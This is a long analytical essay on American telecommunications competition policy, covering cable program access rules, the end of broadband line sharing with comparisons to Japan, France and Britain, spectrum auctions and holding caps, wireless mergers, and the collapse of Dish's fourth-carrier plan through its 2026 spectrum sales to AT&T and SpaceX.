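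The FCC voted four to one in January 2010 to close the terrestrial exemption, according to AP's *FCC closes loophole in cable program access rules* (2010). A rival still had to prove in each case that a refusal significantly hindered it, but the agency would presume harm for regional sports networks. A rival was unlikely to win access to local news, which it could produce itself. This distinction is close to the test for a bottleneck, because a rival cannot produce its own Padres games. An appeals court upheld the approach, according to Next TV's *Court Upholds FCC Closing of Terrestrial Exemption*.

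The cable company Advance/Newhouse objected that it would probably stop investing in regional programming if it had to share it with rivals. The FCC replied that the number of national channels with cable ownership had more than doubled since 1994, even though the ban on exclusive contracts applied to them. That is weak evidence, because the number of channels of every kind was growing. The exemption for programs that rivals could make themselves answers the objection better.

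Enforcement was slow. The FCC noted in 2007 that Cablevision was denying rivals the high-definition versions of its New York sports channels, but it did not rule for Verizon and AT&T until 2011. Cablevision had even refused Verizon in Buffalo, where it had no cable customers to protect. It may have hoped to weaken Verizon elsewhere, a motive the FCC had also seen in the merger of SBC and Ameritech.

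### The end of the ban on exclusive contracts

Congress had set the ban to expire in 2002 unless the FCC found it still necessary. The agency renewed it in 2002 and 2007, then let it lapse on October 5, 2012. The FCC's *Program Access Rules* (2012) explains that cable companies' share of pay-television subscribers had fallen from more than 95 percent in 1992 to 57.4 percent. They also owned fewer popular channels, partly because Time Warner had separated its cable systems from CNN and HBO in 2009.

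When Comcast bought a controlling stake in NBC Universal in 2011, the FCC required it, as a condition of the deal, to keep selling its channels to rivals until January 2018. If Comcast and a rival could not agree on terms, the rival could take the dispute to arbitration. Each side submitted a final offer, and the arbitrator had to choose the one closer to fair market value. An extreme offer was likely to lose, so both sides had a reason to make a moderate one. Nobody had to calculate the cost of a hypothetical efficient channel, whereas state commissions had to make that kind of calculation for telephone wires.

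The FCC found that ending the ban could affect 18 of the country's 108 regional sports channels, after excluding channels that Comcast had to sell anyway and those delivered by land line. It would still presume that an exclusive contract for any of those 18 was harmful. A company also still needed a legitimate business reason to sell a satellite-delivered channel to some rivals in an area but not others.

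The FCC acknowledged that cable companies still dominated many regions and that clustering had increased since 2007. The fall in their national share was therefore not a very good reason to end the ban, because a company's profit from refusing to sell programming to rivals depends on its share of the region. The remaining rules dealt with much of this problem, but a rival that was refused now had to file a complaint and wait for a decision, for which the FCC set its staff a six-month deadline.

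### Would satellite companies have got the channels anyway?

The FCC calls the program access rules a success. Cable companies' rivals had less than 5 percent of subscribers when Congress passed the rules and more than 30 percent by 2010. Satellite companies credited the rules too, although they had an interest in keeping them. But digital satellite television began only in June 1994, and it would probably have taken many customers from cable even without the rules.

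Skeptics can argue that channel owners want viewers and that satellite companies were willing to pay for programming. The argument is fairly strong for national channels, because no cable company served anywhere near 75 percent of the country. In the example above, each would therefore have done better to sell its programming.

Crawford and colleagues provide the best test for regional sports. They used data from 2000 to 2010 to model how households choose television packages and how companies bargain over channels, then simulated what would happen to 26 sports channels if distributors owned them. Without an access rule, rival distributors would lose 4 of the 26 channels and pay 18 percent more on average for the other 22. Owners tended to refuse to sell where the cable company could serve more than about 85 percent of households in the channel's region.

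So most channels would have been for sale, at a higher price. The public also loses little in the model without the access rule. Common ownership of a channel and a cable company brings an average gain of 43 cents per household a month with the rule and 38 or 39 cents without it. Households gain in both cases because a separate channel and cable company each add their own markup, while a combined firm has a reason to charge less and carry the channel more widely.

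These results apply to a market in which satellite companies already had millions of customers. The model does not account for the possibility that a weakened rival invests less. Crawford and colleagues also assume that the access rule works wherever it applies, which is optimistic given how long Verizon waited.

In 1994, by contrast, satellite companies had so few customers that channel owners would have lost little revenue by refusing to sell to them. Cable companies also had stakes in 57 percent of channels in 1992. Some channels belonged to several cable companies, whose combined territories could make even a nationwide refusal profitable. The rule probably mattered most in those early years, and after that mainly for regional sports. DirecTV and Dish had wanted the sports channels in Philadelphia and San Diego for years but could not get them, and both celebrated when the FCC closed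 the gap, according to Next TV's *Satellite, Telco Operators Applaud FCC Program Access Vote*.

Unlike UNE-P, the rule also gave rivals no reason to delay building their own networks. DirecTV had already paid for its own satellite network and needed only the channels, which a cable company could sell to it without giving up any network capacity.

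## Broadband lines: sharing ended, and what other countries did

In the 1990s thousands of American companies sold internet access, but almost none owned a wire into anyone's home. Their customers dialed in with ordinary telephone calls, and the telephone company had to carry those calls because it was a common carrier.

This made it cheap to start an internet provider. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and rents 100 telephone lines, since few customers are online at the same moment. At $30 a month per line, the lines cost $3 a month per customer. If each customer pays $20 a month, $17 is left to cover modems, a connection to the wider internet, staff and profit.

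### The Computer Inquiries

The rules behind this market came from the Computer Inquiries, a series of FCC proceedings that began in 1966. According to *The Network Utility* (Werbach 2011), the agency faced two questions: how to handle computers' need for telephone lines to reach their users, and whether networks of computers might themselves become a kind of public utility. The FCC dealt with the first and kept data processing out of telephone regulation.

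In the second inquiry, in 1980, the FCC separated "basic" transmission from the "enhanced" services that ran over it. A telephone company could sell enhanced services, but it had to offer the underlying transmission to competitors on the same terms. The agency also let internet providers pay a flat monthly fee for their lines, as a grocery store would, instead of the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. Kimmelman and colleagues doubt that the telephone companies would have been so accommodating without these rules, and the companies' treatment of MCI supports that doubt.

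### How a definition closed the lines

Broadband over telephone lines, called DSL, uses the high frequencies of the copper loop and leaves the low ones for voice calls. A rival selling DSL needed its own equipment in the telephone company's building, at the end of the loop. The line-sharing rule that the FCC adopted in November 1999 let the rival lease the high frequencies without leasing the whole loop.

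Suppose a whole loop costs $15 a month to lease and the high frequencies alone cost $5. If a customer pays $40 for DSL and the rival's other costs are $25, the rival earns $10 with line sharing and nothing without it. The incumbent doesn't face this problem, because its voice revenue already covers the loop. After the court defeat described earlier, the FCC dropped the line-sharing requirement in 2003. A rival could still lease the whole loop, but it had to sell voice service as well or find a partner that would.

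Cable companies had never had to share their lines. When AT&T was buying cable systems around 1999, several cities tried to make it open those systems to other internet providers, but a federal appeals court ruled that cities had no power to do so. In March 2002 the FCC classified cable internet as an "information service" and found "no separate offering of telecommunications service" within it.

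The 1996 Act's terms "telecommunications service" and "information service" roughly match the older categories of basic and enhanced services, and common carriage applies only to telecommunications services. A cable company that was selling transmission plus some extras therefore had to sell the transmission to other internet providers too, but if it was selling one inseparable product, they had no right to any part of it.

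Brand X, a small internet provider in California, challenged the ruling and won in the appeals court. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in June 2005. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the law was ambiguous and the FCC's reading was permissible. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the FCC's position to claiming that a pizzeria that delivers does not offer delivery. In August 2005 the FCC gave DSL the same classification, so after a transition period telephone companies no longer had to sell DSL transmission to independent providers.

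An independent provider could now build its own network or ask a competitor for access, which the competitor had no duty to give. In the earlier hypothetical example, building a network cost about twice what customers would pay if only a tenth of homes subscribed. Covad, which sold DSL over leased loops, and the internet provider EarthLink both turned to wireless technology, Hazlett reports, but neither built a third national network.

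Kimmelman and colleagues estimated in 2006 that cable companies had about 60 percent of high-speed customers and telephone companies had 40 percent. Counting only more advanced services, they put the split at 80 to 20. In a town with one company of each kind, those shares give an HHI of 5,200 or 6,800. The lowest possible HHI with two companies is 5,000.

The definition also served a policy that the FCC had already chosen. Between fall 2001 and spring 2002, the agency decided that competition between cable and telephone wires would work better than regulated competition on each wire. This was a reasonable bet at the time. The United States had the fourth-highest rate of broadband subscription among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, with cable in the lead. Canada, which also relied mainly on cable and telephone companies, ranked second.

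### Net neutrality governs traffic, not entry

Once the owner of the wire was also the only company selling internet service over it, people began to worry about how it would treat websites and applications. Edward Whitacre, the head of SBC, added to the worry in 2005 when he complained that companies such as Google and Vonage would like to "use my pipes free" (quoted in Werbach).

Net neutrality is the principle that network owners should not discriminate unreasonably against others' content, devices and services. The law professor Tim Wu, who popularized the term in 2003, preferred direct rules against discrimination to structural remedies such as opening the network to other providers. His approach is easier to administer because regulators do not have to set a lease price, but it is a weaker substitute for the old access right. Net neutrality forbids a household's only broadband company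 from slowing down a rival's video service, but it doesn't give the household another company to buy from.

The FCC adopted its first full set of net neutrality rules in December 2010. An appeals court struck down most of them in January 2014 because the agency had treated broadband companies as common carriers without classifying them that way. In 2015 the FCC did classify broadband as a telecommunications service. It reversed itself in 2017 and restored the classification in 2024.

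On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled that broadband is an information service, which ended the national rules. In Brand X, the Supreme Court had deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law, but in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring in this way. Under the 2025 ruling, the FCC cannot change the definition back on its own, so restoring the rules would probably take an act of Congress.

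Classifying broadband as a telecommunications service did not by itself open existing wires to new companies. The 2015 order adopted that classification, which made an access rule easier to impose, but the FCC declined to require unbundling. As a result, no new companies began selling broadband over existing wires during the more than two years the classification was in force.

### Japan, France and the United Kingdom

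In 2009 the FCC commissioned Harvard's Berkman Center to study broadband in other countries, and the law professor Yochai Benkler led the work. The resulting report, *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), concluded that sharing rules had contributed to the success of many of the leading countries. According to Harvard Law School's *Berkman broadband study stresses open access*, the FCC did not include the findings in the National Broadband Plan it released in March 2010.

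| Country | Sharing began to work | Incumbent's share, about 2009 | Main rivals that began on its lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2001 | A third of DSL, over half of fiber | Softbank, just over a third of DSL |
| France | 2003 | 47% of broadband | Iliad, 24%; SFR, 22% |
| United Kingdom | Late 2005 | 27% of broadband | Several companies, over 36% together |

In 1999 Japan's incumbent, NTT, was promoting an older and more expensive digital service. A start-up called Tokyo Metallic tried to sell DSL and failed, partly because NTT did not have to let competitors install equipment in its buildings. In October 2000 the government required NTT to allow this and to lease its loops and unused fiber at regulated prices. Softbank entered in 2001 with low prices, free modems and free internet calls, and it had 4.9 million subscribers by March 2004. NTT had to switch to DSL and cut its prices. Softbank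 was still reporting very large losses on its broadband network in 2004, so investors paid for some of the early discounts.

France had a sharing rule from January 2001, but hardly anyone used it until regulators lowered the lease prices and began to enforce it. The number of unbundled lines then rose from almost none in February 2003 to more than 250,000 a year later. Iliad's Free service charged €30 a month and kept adding to what that price included. In *Ending the Internet's trench warfare*, Benkler described a French bundle at $33 a month with high-definition television, international calls and internet service twice as fast as Verizon's or Comcast's. The market was still concentrated, with an HHI of about 3,300 based on the national shares of the four largest companies. That is well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, but well below the 5,000 of a market split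 evenly between two companies.

The British case is mainly about enforcement. The incumbent, BT, had to unbundle its lines from 2001, but rivals were using only about 200,000 of them in late 2005. In September 2005 BT agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to put its local network into a separate division called Openreach. BT still owned Openreach, so this was functional separation, a milder remedy than the breakup of AT&T. Openreach had to serve rivals on the same terms, at the same speed and through the same ordering systems as BT's own retail business, so a slow ordering system would have slowed BT's retail business too.

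By the end of 2008, rivals were leasing 5.5 million lines, a third of the country's fixed broadband connections. The share of homes that at least one rival could serve rose from 40 to 83 percent. Ofcom found that the price of a typical set of residential broadband services fell 16 percent a year from 2005 to 2007. Equipment was getting cheaper everywhere, so separation did not cause the whole drop, but the sudden growth in leased lines is hard to explain without it.

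### What happened to fiber

The results for fiber are less clear. NTT kept building fiber even though it had to share the lines, but it had cheap government loans. Its most innovative rival in fiber, K-Opticom, belonged to an electric company and ran its own cables along the company's poles and conduits. Japan's experience therefore supports leasing for copper lines, but for fiber it supports competition between companies with their own networks.

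Free's plan to spend €1 billion on fiber in France by 2012 is one of the better examples of the stepping-stone theory. France Telecom raised its planned spending from €270 million to between €3 billion and €4.5 billion, though it said it would stop at €2 billion if it did not win enough customers. A 2008 law required owners of new buildings to install fiber and open it to every provider. This limited sharing to the part of the network hardest to duplicate. France eventually brought fiber to most of its homes.

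Britain was much slower. Its fastest widely sold service in 2009 was Virgin Media's cable broadband, at 50 megabits a second, while BT planned to offer 40 megabits to 40 percent of homes by 2012. Critics of sharing can reasonably say that BT had little reason to build fiber for its rivals, but BT had also been slow to build it before separation, when few rivals used its lines.

### How far to trust the comparisons

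Americans argued most about the OECD's broadband ranking, which is also one of the least reliable measures. The Berkman Center notes that the United States fell from fourth to 15th in that ranking over the decade. The OECD counted broadband lines per 100 people, although a household usually needs only one line. If every home subscribes, a country with two people per household has 50 lines per 100 people, and a country with 2.5 has 40.

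Countries also differ in income, population density and government spending. Apartment blocks are cheaper to wire than suburbs. Switzerland did well before it had any unbundling, although its government owned most of the incumbent. The Berkman Center reviewed 23 papers on unbundling and investment. Companies or trade groups with a stake in the result had paid for 13 of them, and 12 of those supported the sponsor's position.

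A comparison of France and Germany avoids some of these difficulties. Both had a powerful former state monopoly and little cable broadband. Germany formally required unbundling from 1998, but Deutsche Telekom delayed it in court and at one point charged rivals 13 percent more for a line than it charged its own retail customers. In 2002 France had half as many broadband lines per person as Germany. By 2006 it was slightly ahead, and its prices were lower at every speed. A comparison of two countries cannot settle the question, but it is better evidence than most of the statistical studies.

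At the end of 2005, the United States and Britain both had 16.3 broadband lines per 100 people. The United States had just ended sharing, while Britain had just strengthened it. Three years later, Britain had 28.5 lines per 100 people and the United States had 25.8. But broadband had been growing faster in Britain before the two policies diverged, and its growth there slowed slightly after separation, so the comparison is only weak evidence that sharing helped.

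### Two networks, or a duopoly

Nuechterlein and Shelanski think the American approach worked, because companies with their own networks overtook the Bell companies while regulators were still arguing about leases. Hazlett points out that by the end of 2005 cable companies could sell broadband to about 107 million of the country's 110 million households. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Broadband Competition* (2019), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, contrasts this facilities-based competition with the retail competition more common in Europe. Companies that share a wire have fewer ways to differ than rivals with their own wires, which can offer different speeds and technologies.

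Hazlett also argues that DSL grew faster, in absolute terms and relative to cable, once the FCC partly deregulated it in early 2003. In a later study with Anil Caliskan, he found that by the end of 2006 DSL had 65 percent more subscribers than its earlier growth predicted, compared with 11 percent more for cable. The Berkman Center replied that new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then speed up. DSL started later and had 25,000 subscribers when cable had 350,000, so a forecast based on its early growth was bound to be too low. DSL also overtook cable in Switzerland without any change in sharing rules. The American figures show that DSL could grow without line sharing, but they don't show that ending line sharing caused the growth.

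Kimmelman and colleagues call the same two wires a "cozy duopoly." They calculated that American broadband cost about $20 per megabit over DSL and $10 over cable, while customers in Japan and South Korea paid a tenth as much. Price per megabit exaggerates the gap for households that don't need the extra speed. American cable was half the price of DSL per megabit, but it cost about $60 a month and DSL cost $15. The Berkman Center also compared advertised offers from 78 companies and found American and Canadian firms among those with the lowest speeds and highest prices. That comparison is harder to dismiss, although advertised prices leave out discounts.

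A second network is also expensive. The economist Felix Höffler studied 16 European countries from 2000 to 2004 and found that competition from cable increased broadband subscriptions more than anything else did. He estimated that the gain was probably no larger than the cost of duplicating the network. But in the United States, most of the cable wires were already there, which lowered that cost.

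The cable companies had largely finished that upgrade by about 2002, while rivals still had a right to lease telephone lines. The United States therefore did not have to end DSL sharing to get a second network, though cable companies might have invested less if they had expected to have to share their own lines. Britain kept both kinds of competition, with Virgin Media's cable network holding 23 percent of the market alongside companies that leased lines from BT. This suggests that the FCC gave up some retail competition on the copper lines for little in return.

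The case for the FCC's policy is better for new fiber than for old copper. Verizon began building fiber to homes on a large scale after the FCC exempted it from most sharing requirements in 2003. AT&T and Qwest had the same exemption but built far less in the following years, so freedom from sharing was at most one of the conditions for investment.

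## Spectrum auctions, holding limits and the fall to three wireless carriers

Wireless companies did more to end the Bell companies' hold on telephone service than the entrants that leased Bell lines did. Nuechterlein and Shelanski say that wireless and cable companies showed that real competition comes from firms that build their own networks. That is a fair account of the technology, but the two largest wireless carriers, Verizon Wireless and Cingular, belonged mostly to Bell companies. Every carrier also depended on the government for its most important input, the right to use radio spectrum. Regulators could therefore influence the number of competitors before any carrier built a network.

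### A scarce input that the state hands out

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies. Two companies that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so the FCC licenses each block of frequencies in an area, measured in megahertz (MHz), to one company.

A carrier can handle more traffic by getting more spectrum or by building more towers, because each tower reuses the same frequencies. If a carrier needs 200 towers to serve a city with 10 MHz of spectrum but 100 towers with 20 MHz, and each tower costs $300,000, the second 10 MHz saves it $30 million. That is roughly the most it would pay for that spectrum just to use it. Frequencies below 1,000 MHz, known as low-band, are especially useful because they travel farther and pass through walls more easily. A company can still compete with little spectrum, at a higher cost, but if it has none it must rent from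 a company that has some.

In the 1980s the FCC issued two cellular licenses in each area, with 25 MHz apiece. The local telephone company got one. The FCC awarded the other through hearings and later, when applications piled up, through lotteries. Many lottery entrants had no plan to run a telephone company. One group won the license for Cape Cod and soon sold it to a Bell company for $41 million.

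### How auctions created new carriers

Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. In a much larger auction that ended in March 1995, it sold 99 regional licenses of 30 MHz for about $7 billion. Bidding stayed open on every license until nobody raised a bid on any of them, so a company could assemble neighboring regions and change its plan if one became too expensive.

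Sprint built a national network from licenses it won with several cable companies. Western Wireless, whose VoiceStream business later became T-Mobile, also started its digital network with licenses it won. Nextel instead bought frequencies that taxi and truck dispatchers had used. By the early 2000s the country had six national carriers: Verizon, Cingular, AT&T Wireless, Sprint, Nextel and T-Mobile.

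Carriers' average revenue per minute fell from almost 50 cents in 1994 to about 10 cents a decade later. Kimmelman and colleagues, who found little else to praise in the period, credit new entrants for the drop in wireless prices in the first years after the 1996 Act. Digital equipment was also making each call much cheaper to carry, so competition was only part of the cause. The 1996 Act contributed little, because the auctions came from the earlier law.

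### The block reserved for small companies

Congress also wanted small businesses to have a chance at the new licenses. The FCC reserved 30 MHz in each area for them, gave the smaller bidders a 25 percent discount, and let them pay 10 percent up front and the rest over ten years. The bidding ended in May 1996 at an average price of about $40 per resident. Larger companies had paid about $15 for the same amount of spectrum a year earlier.

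The easy credit probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a license will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $30 million, with equal chances. A company that has to pay in full should bid no more than the average, $90 million. A company that can pay 10 percent and walk away if things go badly risks only its deposit. At a bid of b, it expects to make

½(150 − b) − ½(0.1b)

which stays positive until b reaches about $136 million. The auction therefore favored the bidders most prepared to default.

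NextWave won 63 licenses with bids of $4.7 billion, paid about $500 million, and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. The FCC canceled the licenses and resold them in January 2001 for about $16 billion. But the Supreme Court ruled two years later that bankruptcy law did not let the agency cancel a license just because the holder had stopped paying. NextWave kept the licenses, which it had won through a program for small companies, and sold many of them to Cingular and Verizon, the two largest carriers. Much of this spectrum had gone unused for eight years.

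Some small bidders became lasting competitors. General Wireless also went bankrupt, but it cut its debt in court, renamed itself MetroPCS and sold cheap service without contracts for years. Discounts were still causing trouble in an auction that ended in 2015, when two small companies mostly owned by the satellite television company Dish claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The FCC refused the discounts because it found that Dish controlled the companies, and they gave up some of the licenses they had won. SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026) reports the total from the agency's June 2026 sale of leftover licenses from that auction.

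### The spectrum cap

When the FCC began auctioning licenses, it also limited how much spectrum one company could hold. From 1994, no carrier could hold more than 45 MHz of the main mobile frequencies in any area. About 180 MHz counted toward the limit, so at least four companies had to share those frequencies. The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in late 2001, then abolished it on January 1, 2003. Since then it has reviewed each deal separately.

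Suppose six carriers in a city have 30 MHz each and two of them want to merge. With 60 MHz between them, they would have to give up 15 MHz under the 45 MHz cap, or 5 MHz under the 55 MHz cap. In 2004 the FCC began to use a "screen" of about 70 MHz, above which it would look more closely at a deal. All six carriers could pair off without exceeding the screen, which would leave the city with three carriers and double its HHI for spectrum from 1,667 to 3,333.

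The FCC also screens mergers using carriers' shares of customers. It reviews a merger more closely if it raises the HHI by at least 250, or by at least 100 when the resulting HHI is above 2,800. Each merger in the example would meet the first test, because combining two of six equal companies raises the HHI by 556. A merger that meets either test can still be approved, whereas the cap ruled out any merger that exceeded it.

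The cap's weakness was that a number fixed in megahertz goes out of date. By 2026 the FCC counted 1,123 MHz as suitable and available for mobile service, about six times as much as in the 1990s, and modern phones need far more capacity than voice calls did. Nobody could run a competitive network today with 55 MHz. A limit on chip holdings would face the same problem. But the FCC could have set the cap as a share of the total, as it does for its screen, which uses about one third. The growth in spectrum was therefore a better reason to change the number than to drop the cap.

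### From six carriers to four

| Date | Merger | National carriers left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | Cingular and AT&T Wireless | 5 |
| August 2005 | Sprint and Nextel | 4 |
| December 2011 | AT&T and T-Mobile (abandoned) | 4 |
| April 2020 | T-Mobile and Sprint | 3, with Dish building a fourth network |

Less than two years after the cap ended, Cingular, a joint venture of the Bell companies SBC and BellSouth, bought AT&T Wireless for $41 billion. The purchase gave it more than 55 MHz of spectrum in many cities. The government approved the deal but made Cingular sell customers and spectrum in some areas. Cingular later took the AT&T name. Kimmelman and colleagues wrote in 2006 that wireless prices had leveled off as market shares settled, although studies of prices in 2004 conflicted on whether they were rising or falling.

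In March 2011 AT&T agreed to buy T-Mobile for $39 billion. It argued that it was running out of spectrum and that T-Mobile's licenses would let it extend fast mobile service to 97 percent of Americans. The Justice Department sued to block the deal that August. It calculated that the national HHI would rise by nearly 700 points to more than 3,100 and described T-Mobile as the carrier most likely to undercut the others. AT&T dropped the deal in December and paid T-Mobile a breakup fee that included $3 billion in cash, some spectrum and a roaming agreement.

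T-Mobile then competed as the Justice Department had hoped. It dropped two-year contracts in 2013 and offered to pay the fees that other carriers charged departing customers. Verizon and AT&T brought back unlimited data plans for all customers in early 2017, after T-Mobile and Sprint had promoted their own. The breakup fee and the merger with MetroPCS also helped T-Mobile compete, so the outcome depended on more than keeping four companies. Still, the case is good evidence that a struggling fourth carrier can recover, which regulators would need to consider when Sprint struggled.

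### Bidding to keep a rival out

Auctions normally give a license to the company that can make the best use of it, since that company can pay the most. But an incumbent may also pay to stop a competitor from getting it.

Suppose a license would be worth $1.2 billion to an entrant and $1 billion to an incumbent that only wanted to use it. If the entrant wins, competition will cost the incumbent $600 million in profit, so the incumbent can bid up to $1.6 billion. It wins at just over $1.2 billion. That is about $200 million more than it would earn from using the license, but it is still about $400 million better off than if the entrant had won. The government gets a high price for the license, but customers later pay more for service because there is less competition.

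Keeping rivals out is harder when plenty of spectrum is for sale. If five such licenses are available and the entrant needs only one, the incumbent has to overpay by $200 million for each, or $1 billion in total, to protect $600 million. It is also harder when several incumbents would share the loss. Three incumbents that would each lose $200 million might each hope that another will outbid the entrant.

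The Justice Department raised this concern with the FCC in 2013, as the commission prepared to buy low-band frequencies from television stations and resell them to wireless carriers. Verizon and AT&T already held most of the low-band spectrum in use by carriers. In the auction, held in 2016 and 2017, the FCC reserved up to 30 MHz in each area for companies with less than about a third of the low-band spectrum there. To protect the government's revenue, the reserve took effect only after bids reached a set level.

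T-Mobile spent $8 billion and won the most spectrum. Dish spent $6.2 billion, AT&T less than $1 billion, and Verizon nothing. T-Mobile used its licenses to improve its weak rural coverage. But because Verizon didn't bid, we can't tell from the auction whether the large carriers would have overpaid to exclude rivals if there had been no reserve.

The FCC restricted large holders from buying the reserved licenses on resale for only six years. Dish acquired its 600 MHz licenses in this auction, and they now belong to AT&T. A reserve can determine who first buys spectrum, but it has little influence over who ends up with the spectrum unless it also limits resale.

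### Roaming and the right to rent a network

A small carrier needs roaming, the use of another carrier's network outside its own coverage, because its customers expect their phones to work when they travel. In 2007 the FCC made automatic voice roaming a common carrier duty, which meant carriers had to offer it on just and reasonable terms. It added data roaming in 2011 but required only "commercially reasonable" terms, because the law did not let it treat mobile data as common carriage. Verizon sued, and an appeals court upheld the rule in December 2012, partly because carriers could still negotiate individual deals.

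The looser standard matters because the price can make a roaming right worthless. If a regional carrier's customers pay $50 a month and use one gigabyte while traveling, a roaming charge of $2 per gigabyte is a minor expense for the carrier, but a charge of $15 could take its whole profit. Roaming also requires the smaller company to have a network of its own somewhere.

Mobile virtual network operators, or MVNOs, sell wireless service over another company's network. The FCC required the main carriers to allow resale of their service until November 2002, when it let the rule expire because it believed competition had made it unnecessary. Since then, an MVNO has had to find a carrier willing to sell it access.

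Some carriers have been willing to let other companies resell their service. Comcast and other cable companies sold spectrum to Verizon in 2012 and got the right to resell its service as part of the deal. By the end of 2024, Comcast and Charter together had more than 15 million mobile lines, and they often undercut the carriers' prices. This is the most successful leasing arrangement in American wireless, and no access rule required it. But the cable companies had spectrum that Verizon wanted, and Verizon has had no duty to offer the same terms to anyone else.

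### T-Mobile, Sprint and the plan for a new fourth carrier

T-Mobile and Sprint announced their merger in April 2018. They argued that together they could build a better 5G network, because Sprint had a lot of high-capacity spectrum and T-Mobile had long-range spectrum. In July 2019, the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that was meant to replace Sprint with Dish as a competitor.

Under the settlement, Dish bought Boost and Sprint's other prepaid brands for $1.4 billion. It also got the right to lease T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own, an option to buy Sprint's 800 MHz licenses for about $3.6 billion, and first refusal on many cell sites and stores that the merged company no longer needed. Dish promised to cover 70 percent of the population with 5G by June 2023 and faced payments of up to $2.2 billion if it missed its deadlines. The settlement relied on the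 same stepping-stone theory as UNE-P but added an end date and a penalty.

A group of states had sued in June 2019 to block the merger, and they continued their case after the settlement. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled for the companies. He thought Sprint was too weak to remain a serious competitor and expected Dish to become one. The merger closed on April 1.

The plan depended on T-Mobile, which was both Dish's supplier and its competitor. In 2021 Dish complained that T-Mobile was shutting down an old Sprint network too early, while many Boost customers still had phones that needed it. The Justice Department wrote to both companies with its concerns, and T-Mobile delayed the shutdown by three months. That summer Dish signed a ten-year deal to use AT&T's network, so competition between the large carriers gave Dish some protection.

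Dish reported that it had met the 70 percent target on time, but few customers moved to the new network. The FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026) puts Dish's subscribers at 9.4 million in 2020 and about 7 million at the end of 2024. Dish's parent, EchoStar, said in May 2025 that only 1.3 million of them used its own network. Like SBC's promise to enter 30 cities, the target measured where a company was present, not whether anyone bought its service.

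The costs suggest why Dish struggled. According to the FCC's second order titled *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), Dish's wireless subsidiary and related companies spent more than $13 billion on the network from 2020 to 2025. At 15 percent a year, the rate in the earlier examples, that comes to about $1.95 billion. Excluding the cost of the spectrum, this is about $23 a month for each of 7 million customers, or $125 for each of the 1.3 million who were on the network. An EchoStar executive told the FCC that the rates in its newest deal with AT&T would be lower than the cost of using its own network.

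### Where Dish's spectrum went

In 2024 the FCC gave Dish more time to finish building its network. The next chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to the extension and threatened in 2025 to revoke Dish's licenses after SpaceX alleged that Dish "barely uses" some of the spectrum (Ars Technica, *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum*, 2026). EchoStar skipped some interest payments that May and June but later made two of them.

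EchoStar agreed to sell about 50 MHz of spectrum to AT&T for $23 billion on August 26, and other licenses to SpaceX for $17 billion on September 7. The FCC then dropped its investigations of EchoStar, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025). The threat of license revocation probably determined the timing of the sales, but it didn't cause EchoStar's loss of more than 2 million customers before 2025.

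The FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) calls this the end of the country's most ambitious attempt to build a fourth national operator. Dish had told thousands of suppliers that it no longer had to honor their contracts, and tower companies were claiming more than $9 billion. The FCC required EchoStar to set aside $2.4 billion for the companies that had built and served the network.

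Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on June 30, facing more than 200 lawsuits. AT&T's purchase closed on July 28. A month after the bankruptcy filing, the FCC ruled that the $2.4 billion fund could not be used to repay an $8.8 billion loan from another EchoStar subsidiary. A federal judge has since released Dish from its promise to build and run a national 5G network, at the Justice Department's own request, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

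### How the FCC reviewed AT&T's purchase

The approval of the AT&T sale illustrates what replaced the cap. The FCC's trigger for all spectrum was 385 MHz out of 1,123, and AT&T crossed it in only ten markets, with less than 1 percent of the population. The trigger for low-band spectrum was 68 MHz out of 204, and AT&T crossed it in 354 markets, with about 65 percent of the population. Its average share of low-band spectrum in those markets would be about 37 percent.

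A cap at one third would have forced AT&T to give up some licenses in all of those places. The FCC noted that its screens are "not a hard cap" and looked at the competitors in each market. Verizon and T-Mobile also had substantial low-band spectrum and, nearly everywhere, extensive networks, so the FCC concluded that AT&T's purchase was unlikely to keep either from competing. It did not apply the HHI test for customer concentration because no customers were changing hands.

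The advocacy groups Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute objected that the sale would remove a possible fourth network. The FCC replied that EchoStar had only 1.2 percent of U.S. wireless connections and already relied mainly on other companies' networks. That figure understates EchoStar's share of phone customers, because the total includes connected cars, watches and other devices. Still, the agency was right that EchoStar was not much of a competitor by then. The two groups conceded that AT&T was better placed to use the spectrum and catch up with its two rivals.

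The harder problem is that each review starts from the market the last one left. Officials approved a merger in 2020 because they expected Dish to become the fourth network. In 2026 they let Dish sell because it had not done so, and they did not have to consider whether the earlier merger should have gone ahead.

The firm limits that remained were also temporary. The FCC had capped each company's holdings in the 3.45 GHz band at 40 MHz for four years. It waived this cap for AT&T in a smaller deal in August 2025 (FCC, 2025), and the cap expired on January 4, 2026, four months before the EchoStar approval.

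### SpaceX as a possible fourth carrier

The FCC expects SpaceX to compete with the existing carriers, possibly bringing prices down. In *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026), it approved the transfer of about 65 MHz of spectrum for service directly from satellites to phones, with deadlines comparable to those for a ground network. The licenses go first to a trust, and the companies expect SpaceX to take them over around November 30, 2027.

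Satellites reach remote places well but have trouble providing coverage indoors. Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, reports that SpaceX agreed in October to buy 800 MHz licenses from the investment firm Grain Management, reportedly for $8 billion, to improve its indoor coverage. Grain had bought them from T-Mobile earlier in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX buys more mobile spectrum in 800MHz band*. They are apparently the same Sprint licenses that Dish could have bought for $3.6 billion under the 2019 settlement but did not. Dish seems to have lacked money more than good spectrum to buy.

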